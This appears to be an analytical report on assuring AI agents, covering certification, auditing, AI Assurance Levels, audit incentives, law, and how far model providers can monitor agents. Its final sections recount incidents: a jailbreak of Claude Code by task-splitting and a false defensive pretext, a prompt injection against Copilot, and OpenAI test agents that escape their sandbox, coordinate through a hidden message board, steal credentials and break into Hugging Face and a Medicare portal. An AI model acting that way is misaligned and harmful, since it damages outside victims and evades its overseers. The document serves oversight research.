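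The company that supplies an agent hires an audit firm, which reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs. Schellman, the first audit firm to take part, says it collects and reports on evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The Italian news site TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AI runs and analyses about 5,000 tests before people make the final check. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. AIUC also offers liability insurance, and Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025) reports that its cost and availability depend on the audit results.

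AIUC also decides who may audit. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become fully accredited after AIUC observed it carrying out an audit. UKAS observes certifiers in much the same way, but unlike AIUC, it does not also write the standard, issue the certificate and sell the insurance.

A good argument for keeping these jobs together is that insurance claims would show which failures cost money, and AIUC could then change its requirements and tests to look for them. The tests would also show which agents are expensive to insure. *AIUC-1*, a podcast with people from AIUC and Schellman, adds that a tester has "skin in the game" when its insurance business depends on the results. An ordinary certifier gets its fee whether or not the agent later fails.

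Zeltser reports that Zack Korman, a security researcher, sees conflicts of interest at every step of the same arrangement. AIUC has a reason to write requirements that its customers can meet and to let them pass, because certificates bring in business and make it possible to sell insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC may also have a conflict through its investors, who include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025), because it may well have to test agents built on Anthropic's models.

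AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies for a licensed carrier, which pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may depend partly on losses.

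Suppose, using invented figures, that a policy costs €100,000 a year and AIUC keeps €20,000, plus a €5,000 bonus if losses stay low. After a €1 million fraud, AIUC would lose its bonus and the carrier would bear nearly all the remaining loss. Repeated losses could lead the carrier to drop AIUC, so AIUC has an interest in careful testing, but a much weaker one than "skin in the game" suggests.

Even an insurer that paid every claim itself would have slightly different interests from the manufacturer, because it can profit from a risky agent if the premium is high enough and can exclude harms it does not want to cover. The insurer gains from estimating risk accurately, but the manufacturer sees only that the agent passed, and would learn more from seeing the premium.

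Zeltser also warns that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and lets the supplier choose what to certify. The software firm could obtain a certificate for a version of the purchasing agent that can only read the ledger, and then sell the version that can make payments. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

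Better rules could remove much of this conflict. BSI also publishes standards and sells certification, but an outside accreditation body checks its certification business. AIUC could also let an outside body accredit its auditors. Its partnership with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, may be a step in that direction, because it brings in an older profession with its own rules on independence. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that the partnership combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1. Bramwell (2026) reported the partnership on 19 October in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, but two weeks later Sensiba was still calling AIUC "the accrediting body".

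### Consensus and the pace of model releases

AIUC can revise its framework every quarter because it does not need the agreement of national bodies. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. ISO works much more slowly. ISO/IEC 42006 came out more than four months late, about a year and a half after the standard it supports. In 2026, AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra only two months after testing GPT-5.6 Sol on its cyber ranges, and the two models behaved very differently.

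This delay matters more for some requirements than for others. A rule that a company must retest an agent before switching models will still make sense after many new models, but a list of attacks the agent must resist can be out of date before the committee votes on it. ISO would do best to standardise the procedure and leave the list to someone who can revise it every few weeks, though whoever keeps the list would then have much of the power to decide who passes.

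Even if its committees worked faster, ISO still couldn't see what a particular agent does. It has no access to the manufacturer's ledger and no power to hold a payment. It could hire inspectors, but it would then be judging companies against its own criteria, and someone else would have to check its work.

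## Independent auditors: checking claims and signing an opinion

An independent auditor signs an opinion on a company's claim for people who cannot check it themselves, such as the company's bank or insurer. An auditor mainly does two of the seven assurance tasks: testing against criteria, and verifying claims and records.

### From a claim to a signed opinion

An auditor can check a specific claim, such as the manufacturer's statement to its bank that, from January to June, its purchasing agent released no payment above €10,000 before a clerk had approved it. The claim "our purchasing agent is safe" is too vague to check.

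The criteria state what counts as approval. For example, it must come from an authorised clerk, cover the same amount and account as the payment, and have an earlier timestamp. The criteria should also cover payments the agent has split to stay under the limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, suggests taking criteria from laws, standards and a company's own commitments. It adds that nobody has yet written a set for such models that is both detailed enough and widely accepted.

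The auditor and the manufacturer then agree on which version of the agent, which bank accounts and which months the audit will cover. A badly chosen scope can make a true opinion misleading. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". In one of their examples, an audit covers only a company's best-behaved system, but readers take it as a verdict on all of the company's systems. If the manufacturer also runs a copy of the agent with a higher payment limit at a subsidiary, the auditor has to state in the report that the audit excluded that copy, and explain why.

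The auditor then weighs the evidence. A manager's assurance that clerks approve everything is weak evidence. The agent's logs are better, and the bank's statements are better still because neither the manufacturer nor the software firm wrote them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference if a company withholds records without a good reason, as auditing standards for company accounts already provide.

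The auditor should list every payment above €10,000 from the bank statements and then look for its approval in the logs, because an auditor who starts from the logs will never notice any payment missing from them. If there are 600 payments above €10,000, a program can check them all. To find out whether the clerks actually looked at the invoices, the auditor needs interviews and a sample of approvals. If the auditor examines 60 approvals at random and finds nothing wrong, up to about 5% of all the approvals could still be careless, by the rule of three used earlier for the red team's runs. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, measures and pass marks before anyone sees a result, so that nobody can later pick a measure on which the agent happens to do well.

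The manufacturer sees the draft findings and may correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. The auditor records any objections the manufacturer raises, then signs an opinion, which may agree with the claim, agree with reservations or reject it. An auditor who could not get enough evidence should decline to give an opinion. Signing seems to help. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits in which results improved once lead auditors had to sign their findings.

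The auditor's report gives the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusion, the reasoning and any recommended repairs. Under the proposal, the company's board receives the full report, while outsiders receive a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

An auditor has to check a specific claim against criteria set beforehand. A red team is free to choose its own attacks. A capability evaluation measures what a model or agent can do, such as how often it takes control of a simulated network, and produces a number with no pass mark. Auditors can use both kinds of work as evidence if they check how the testers did it. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders who examine frontier models mostly evaluate them and seldom verify claims, partly because the companies have made few claims specific enough to verify.

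### What the auditor could sign, and what it would leave out

The auditor of the purchasing agent could then sign a sentence such as "Every payment above €10,000 that left the listed accounts between 1 January and 30 June had prior approval from an authorised clerk." If the software firm cooperates, the auditor could also confirm that the firm ran the security tests it advertises and that the results match its brochure.

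The opinion would not cover July. It would cover a forged €9,000 invoice, which needs no approval, only if the manufacturer had made a separate claim about forgeries. The auditor also could not promise that the model behind the agent will stay the same, since the model provider decides that.

Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. That seems too strong for the claim about approvals, because the bank statements would show an unapproved payment whichever model made it. But their argument holds for any claim about how the agent will treat future invoices, because that depends heavily on the model.

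Readers of audit reports tend to overlook such omissions. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". The public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor promised less than that. A manufacturer that sees "audited" on the software firm's website may well make the same mistake.

An auditor could shorten the delay between a payment and its audit by connecting to the ledger and checking each payment as the agent makes it. But it should not block payments, because it would then be helping to run the agent and would have to judge its own decisions at the end of the year. A better contract cannot remove this limit, because it comes from the auditor's role.

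### Why agents are hard to audit

The approval claim is easy to audit because it concerns past events that left records in two places. Professional auditors of agents describe much harder work in interviews collected in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a group that promotes AI assurance. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, calls agents "the hardest things to evaluate" because they can meet so many different situations. He says a repeatable test is very difficult. If the client has not built the infrastructure for one, an outside auditor can do some red teaming, or test components one at a time and then judge that the whole is "probably safe to use".

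That second method can miss failures that appear only when the components work together, such as the split payment. Brown's remark also means that an audit's quality depends on how well the client has prepared for it. If the software firm does not keep old versions of its instructions, nobody can rerun the January version of the agent in July.

Choosing the criteria for an audit is also difficult. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps her clients define good performance "a hundred percent of the time", because clear standards do not exist. Criteria written this way can fit the client's business well, but they make two auditors' results hard to compare, and an auditor who helped write them may be slow to conclude that they were too lenient. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that buyers and auditors often fail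 to say what they are evaluating.

It is also unclear who pays if an agent passes its audit and then causes a loss. An auditor might earn €50,000 for examining an agent that could lose millions. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will therefore turn down the riskiest systems, where their work would be most valuable. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, and warn against a version that would leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable.

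All of these people sell or promote assurance, so they have an interest in calling for more of it. This makes their accounts of the difficulties more believable, since they gain little by admitting that assurance is hard to deliver. Most of the difficulties can be removed with work. Clients can keep better records, standards bodies can write criteria, and legislatures can settle who is liable.

### Four levels of assurance

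Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to help readers distinguish between audit opinions that sound alike but rest on different work. Two auditors may both report no serious problem, even though one spent three weeks with a test account and the other spent a year reading internal records. The levels apply to audits of companies that develop frontier models, defined as those no more than a year behind the best. The scheme would cover the purchasing agent's model provider if its models are that capable, and the software firm only if it significantly extends what the model can do.

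| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Obvious errors and glaring gaps in documentation | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; incident records; interviews across departments | Careless practice and selective reporting in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
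| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year |

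The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use, but still assumes that the company is not trying to deceive anyone. Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who expects the company to cheat. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

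An audit's level measures confidence in its findings, whether or not they are favorable. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice by the end of 2025. They say its first examples include METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they call both dates uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

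The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the proposal states. Some contributors also work for METR, AIUC or Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and these organisations would be in greater demand if developers followed the proposal's advice.

An opinion at any level also goes out of date. Under the proposal, each opinion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would lapse when one of them changes. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, review new models as they come out, and use software to monitor settings that can change daily. This division is sensible, but it works only if the company discloses its changes or lets the auditor detect them. Developers often update their models without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them.

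### What happens when the client pays

In most audits, the company under examination chooses the auditor and pays the fee. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient even if nobody takes a bribe. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and other clients may hear about it, while an auditor known for leniency will get more work. Auditors also have an incentive to skip the tests, because one who already knows what the report will say can charge less than one who does the measurements.

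*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the arrangement changes. It studied factories that the state requires to have their pollution audited every year. The rules already looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and false reports could cost a firm its licence. But the factories hired and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

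The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half into a new system by lot and left the rest in the old one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
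- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings sat just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more honestly when the factory neither chose nor paid them. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

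The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Repeat checks alone would do little if factories could still reward a lenient auditor with more work, and side payments could easily undermine a higher fee alone. They have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that pay for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries.

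The reasoning about incentives should apply easily to AI, because software auditors want to be rehired just as chimney auditors do. The repeat checks are harder to copy because two auditors of an agent may not agree on what to measure, whereas two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney. The checks would suit work that auditors can repeat exactly, such as matching payments to approvals or rerunning a saved test many times on a frozen version of the agent.

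Surprising a model provider is also difficult. The factories did not know when the second team would come, but a provider that hosts the model can technically see every test an auditor sends. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' tests without permission, and describe secure test environments that would make this promise easier to enforce.

A lottery also needs enough auditors and companies to draw from. The new system had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of factories, but only a few companies train frontier models, and few auditors know enough to examine them. A lottery would work better for agent builders, because there are far more of them and auditing their products takes less specialised knowledge.

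Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers and a fund that a regulator or industry body would fill through a levy. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence on any of them, but at AAL-3 they would forbid payment by the company under audit. For now, they would also limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client. Other professions set the limit at 10% or 15%, which may be too low for a market with so few clients.

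### Few evaluators, and all of them need access

Few people could do such audits. Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Outside the companies that develop frontier models, probably only a few hundred people assess the models' safety full time. These figures come from public information from around the end of 2025. The UK government counts 524 companies with about 12,500 employees in the British AI assurance market, but independent assessors are a fairly small part of it.

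Private evaluators are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs its permission to test next year's model, and so has a reason to soften this year's criticism. The Gujarat reforms did not face this problem because factories could not lawfully refuse an audit. A central fund for AI audits would therefore work much better alongside a legal right of access.

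### Laws that create a demand for audits

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) give the date as 7 July. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but neither required an independent audit.

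The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually. It must also publish a redacted version of the report, as the Illinois Senate Democrats explain. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, about the price of one AAL-2 audit, and $3 million for later ones.

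Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the act as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. How much they must demonstrate depends on the criteria. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), each large developer writes, publishes and follows its own framework for catastrophic risks. The auditor will therefore largely be checking whether a company kept the commitments it chose to make. An audit may be easier to pass if the developer's framework is vague than if it is exact.

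The act also leaves developers to hire their own auditors, as Gujarat did before the experiment. Requiring audits creates more work for auditors, including lenient ones. Illinois could amend the act so that a public body assigns auditors. None of this would apply directly to the purchasing agent, because a wrongly paid invoice is not a catastrophe and the software firm does not train frontier models.

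Two California bills from 2025 deal with AI auditors and certifiers. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, and an equally strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. Writing about such proposals in general, Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. AB 1405, which is more modest, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

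In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals because the standards needed for the other two are still immature. In its first year, a consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills that assurance work requires, and list the information that auditors need from their clients. Professional certification or registration could come later, perhaps for auditors first. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026.

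Brown would start with accreditation, because clients cannot tell which firms are able to do the work. The British plan could also help clients identify competent firms, if employing certified individuals becomes a sign of competence. It would do less about incentives, since Gujarat's auditors already had degrees and certificates when they reported false passes.

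## Model providers: what they can see and stop while agents run

An auditor examines the purchasing agent's payments after the agent has made them, but the model provider is involved during each one, because the agent's software sends a request to the provider's servers whenever it needs the model to choose the next step. The provider is therefore well placed to do two of the seven assurance tasks, watching the agent operate and intervening. How well it does them depends on what the requests contain and whether anyone at the provider notices a problem in them.

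### One payment, request by request

A steel supplier emails an invoice for €12,000. The software firm's program picks up the email and sends the model a request containing the agent's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the text of the invoice. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The first call is for the purchase order. The model cannot look up the order itself, so the software firm's program does it in the manufacturer's accounting system. The program then sends a second request, which usually repeats the conversation so far and adds the result. The same exchange then retrieves the goods receipt, after which the model returns a call to pay €12,000 to the supplier's account. The program holds the payment until a clerk approves it, then passes it to the bank.

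| Stage | What the provider can record | What the provider does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | The software firm's account, the instructions, the tool descriptions and the invoice text | Proof that the supplier really sent the email |
| The model asks for the order | The tool call and its inputs | Whether the program ran the call, altered it or blocked it |
| The result comes back | The text that the program passes on | The rest of the ledger |
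| The model asks for payment | The call, with the amount and the account | The clerk's approval or refusal |
| The bank pays | Nothing, unless the program mentions it in a later request | The transfer itself |

If the clerk refuses the payment or the bank rejects it, the provider's record may look the same as if the money had gone out. The program can report the outcome in a later request, but the provider cannot check that report.

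Kovrr's *The Three Questions Every AI Telemetry Claim Should Survive* (2026) distinguishes records of intent, which show what an agent tried to do, from records of effect, which show what changed. In one attack it describes, hidden instructions in a bug report led GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, to leak a token that gave full write access to the user's code. The agent's log recorded only a completed tool call, as it would have for harmless work. Kovrr sells software that compares agents' logs with other records, so it has an interest in this argument, but the purchasing agent's case supports it, because the bank statement is a record of effect that the provider never sees.

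Even the software firm has trouble tracing human approvals. OpenTelemetry, a shared format for software logs, has a draft vocabulary for AI systems. Kovrr checked all 67 relevant fields in it and found none for recording a person's approval of an action. Four of the five coding agents Kovrr tested recorded approvals anyway, each in its own format.

The provider can see the manufacturer's rules only if somebody has written them into the agent's instructions. The €10,000 limit is in the software firm's code, and the purchasing manager's habit of phoning every new supplier is probably not written down anywhere. A provider that sees a tool call for €12,000 therefore cannot tell whether it breaks a rule.

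### What Anthropic learned from a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much a provider can reconstruct from such requests. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from agents that outside customers had built on Anthropic's models. They had to study each call separately because Anthropic has "no reliable way" to link independent requests from these customers into a single agent run.

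A request includes whatever earlier conversation the customer's program sends with it, so the provider can see some of what led up to a call. But an agent may start a new conversation for each invoice or hand parts of a job to other agents, and the software firm may send many manufacturers' traffic through one account. If the purchasing agent replaced a refused payment with two smaller ones in separate conversations, the provider could receive all three calls with no sign that they were related.

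Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These estimates are rough. When staff checked the classifications, they found that some recorded human involvement where there was none. But a customer's employees may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

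Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests. It could not check whether the trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many calls that looked like data theft came from security tests. A provider that suspended every account behind such calls would probably cut off some of its customers' red teams.

Privacy protections also limited the study. The researchers could not read the underlying requests, and their system dropped any group of similar calls that came from too few customers. An unusual agent at a single manufacturer would therefore never have appeared in the results. Staff who investigate abuse may be able to read more, but they would still lack the manufacturer's ledger and bank statements.

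Anthropic knew much more about Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it could follow each session from start to finish. It found that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. It could not analyse the purchasing agent's sessions in this way, although the same model might be making the decisions in both agents.

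### Arrangements that widen or narrow the view

When the provider also runs the agent, it can record what each tool did and which steps the user approved, but it has to build the means to do so. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Anthropic released a research agent, users complained that it missed facts that were easy to find. Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search terms, a poor choice of sources or broken tools. They located the failures only after they added detailed tracing of the agent's runs.

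When a provider runs the agent, the customer may also see less of what it does. Levy and Berger point out that people who build agents on hosted platforms may have no access to logs or to the history of the agent's permissions. They describe an agent that an employee built in the legal department of a large aerospace company, which came to handle sensitive work. When somebody asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly, nobody could answer. Levy and Berger's tool for checking such agents has to mark private settings as "not externally verifiable" when the platform does not show them.

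Some customers buy a model through a cloud company, which may run the model on its own machines under its own contracts. Requests then go to the cloud company, which can watch for abuse and suspend accounts. The model provider's contract with the cloud company determines how much the provider learns. The provider can still improve the model, but it may hear about a problem only if the cloud company reports it.

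Other customers negotiate a promise that the provider will delete each request soon after answering it. Automatic filters can still check requests as they pass through, but nobody can search them later. This seriously hampers investigators, who often learn what to look for only after an attack. The promise also protects trade secrets and medical files in customers' requests, so a provider cannot simply refuse to make it.

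Users can also split a job between providers. A criminal might use one provider's model to imitate a supplier's writing style and another's to find out who approves payments at the manufacturer. Each request could look harmless, and neither provider would see the fraud. A provider can sometimes connect accounts within its own service through shared payment details or internet addresses, but providers would have to exchange information to connect activity across companies. Honest customers split jobs too. The software firm might use a cheap model from one provider to read invoices and a more capable one from another to decide on payments.

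The provider cannot see how a model is used once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the software firm runs them on its own computers. It receives no requests, has no account to suspend, and cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Contracts can change how long a provider keeps requests or what a cloud company must report, but a contract with one customer cannot restore control over weights that anybody can download.

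### What only a provider can do quickly

A provider's main advantage is that it serves many customers. Suppose a criminal sends the same forged invoice, containing hidden instructions, to 50 companies whose agents use the same model. Each company sees one odd invoice, but the provider can see the same text arrive 50 times if it keeps the requests and searches them for repetition.

The provider can also suspend an account, which stops the agent at its next request. In the purchasing agent's case, this would not recall a payment the bank had already made, and it could stop the agents of all the software firm's other customers. The manufacturer can take the much narrower step of revoking the agent's access to its bank account. But if the software firm is dishonest, or a criminal has built the agent, the provider may be the only company able and willing to stop it.

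Finally, the provider can change the model or its filters for everybody who uses its service. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that safeguards could reduce its models' tendency to break into systems outside the scope of a test to less than 1% of its former level. The models ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. A provider can impose all of these safeguards only on agents it runs itself. For the purchasing agent, it can change the model and the filters, but the software firm writes the rest. A hurried change may also break agents that were working well, and their builders may not know why.

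In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. In November it published a report blaming GTG-1002, its name for a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used the agent to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Its operators told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The company investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and authorities, and improved its detection of similar activity.

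Each victim could see only the attack on its own network, but Anthropic could see activity against many of them in the attackers' accounts. Anthropic was also better placed than usual because it ran the product the attackers used.

Security researchers criticised the report because it contained no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file signatures, which other defenders use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Some also doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up credentials. Without more technical detail, outsiders cannot check the figure of 80% to 90%, and Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as capable and its staff as alert. Its claim that it found and closed the accounts is more modest and easier to believe, though it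 closed them only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

Anthropic had to find GTG-1002's activity among the traffic of its paying customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI could monitor its own agents much more easily, because it had built the test, ran the models and the computers, and had no customer's privacy to protect. It still did not realise until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

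The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal program called Artifactory. Agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet, and they used it as a message board. They then searched Hugging Face for the answers to their test. OpenAI gives the following timeline in its August 2026 technical report.

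| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory during training | An internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff received an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded Artifactory | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control, rebuilt the program and blocked the known routes |
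| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Had restarted cyber tests the day before |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not notice the attack |
| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert and began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | | Linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
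| 25 July | | Had stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and to move through the network. Two weeks before the break-in, they had most of the facts they needed, but the employees on call judged that the run could continue. OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Better logs would not have fixed the on-call decision or the leaders' lack of understanding.

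The volume of activity did not expose the agents either. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their review did not cover the June alert.

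OpenAI discovered its link to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July partly by luck. The alert of 19 July came from an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack. While cleaning up, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory program during its own investigation. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had cut off the attackers on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert.

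Staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests after the July alert. The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen access to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of the machine their environment ran on. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. They then worked quickly, and in the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. But OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same model family on 29 July, four days after it says it stopped the main model.

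These were internal tests, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards that protect its products. OpenAI says its filters for customers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, and that a second model that reviews risky tool calls in Codex would have caught most of the dangerous actions. The case is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI monitors paying customers, but it is much stronger evidence that a provider can miss what its own agents are doing even when it has nearly complete records of them.

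### The Medicare portal

Another of OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government website in June, and OpenAI took even longer to notice. The agent, an experimental internal model, was tasked with researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Then, early on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it found a way into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

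OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. The team found the break-in during a review of "billions" of past training and test runs, which the company had begun after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent had entered it.

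OpenAI already had the records, but nobody looked at them in the right way until another incident gave them a reason to. If OpenAI had deleted the runs in June, as it might for a customer with a no-retention contract, its later search would have found nothing.

OpenAI's account also changed after the search. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports. Both said OpenAI had found no access to individual patients' records. The change suggests that OpenAI's first review was incomplete.

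OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and for the company's response. Services Australia also had a chance to notice the access, since the agent had run commands on its server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also complained that OpenAI had given no notice until 10 September. A law or contract with a deadline for telling victims could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but better monitoring would not have.

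### Automatic monitors and written reasoning

Staff could not read billions of runs, so OpenAI now relies more on automatic monitors. They check an agent's tool calls and its written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do. OpenAI is extending these monitors to the training and testing of its most capable models, which had received less attention than its internal coding agents. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

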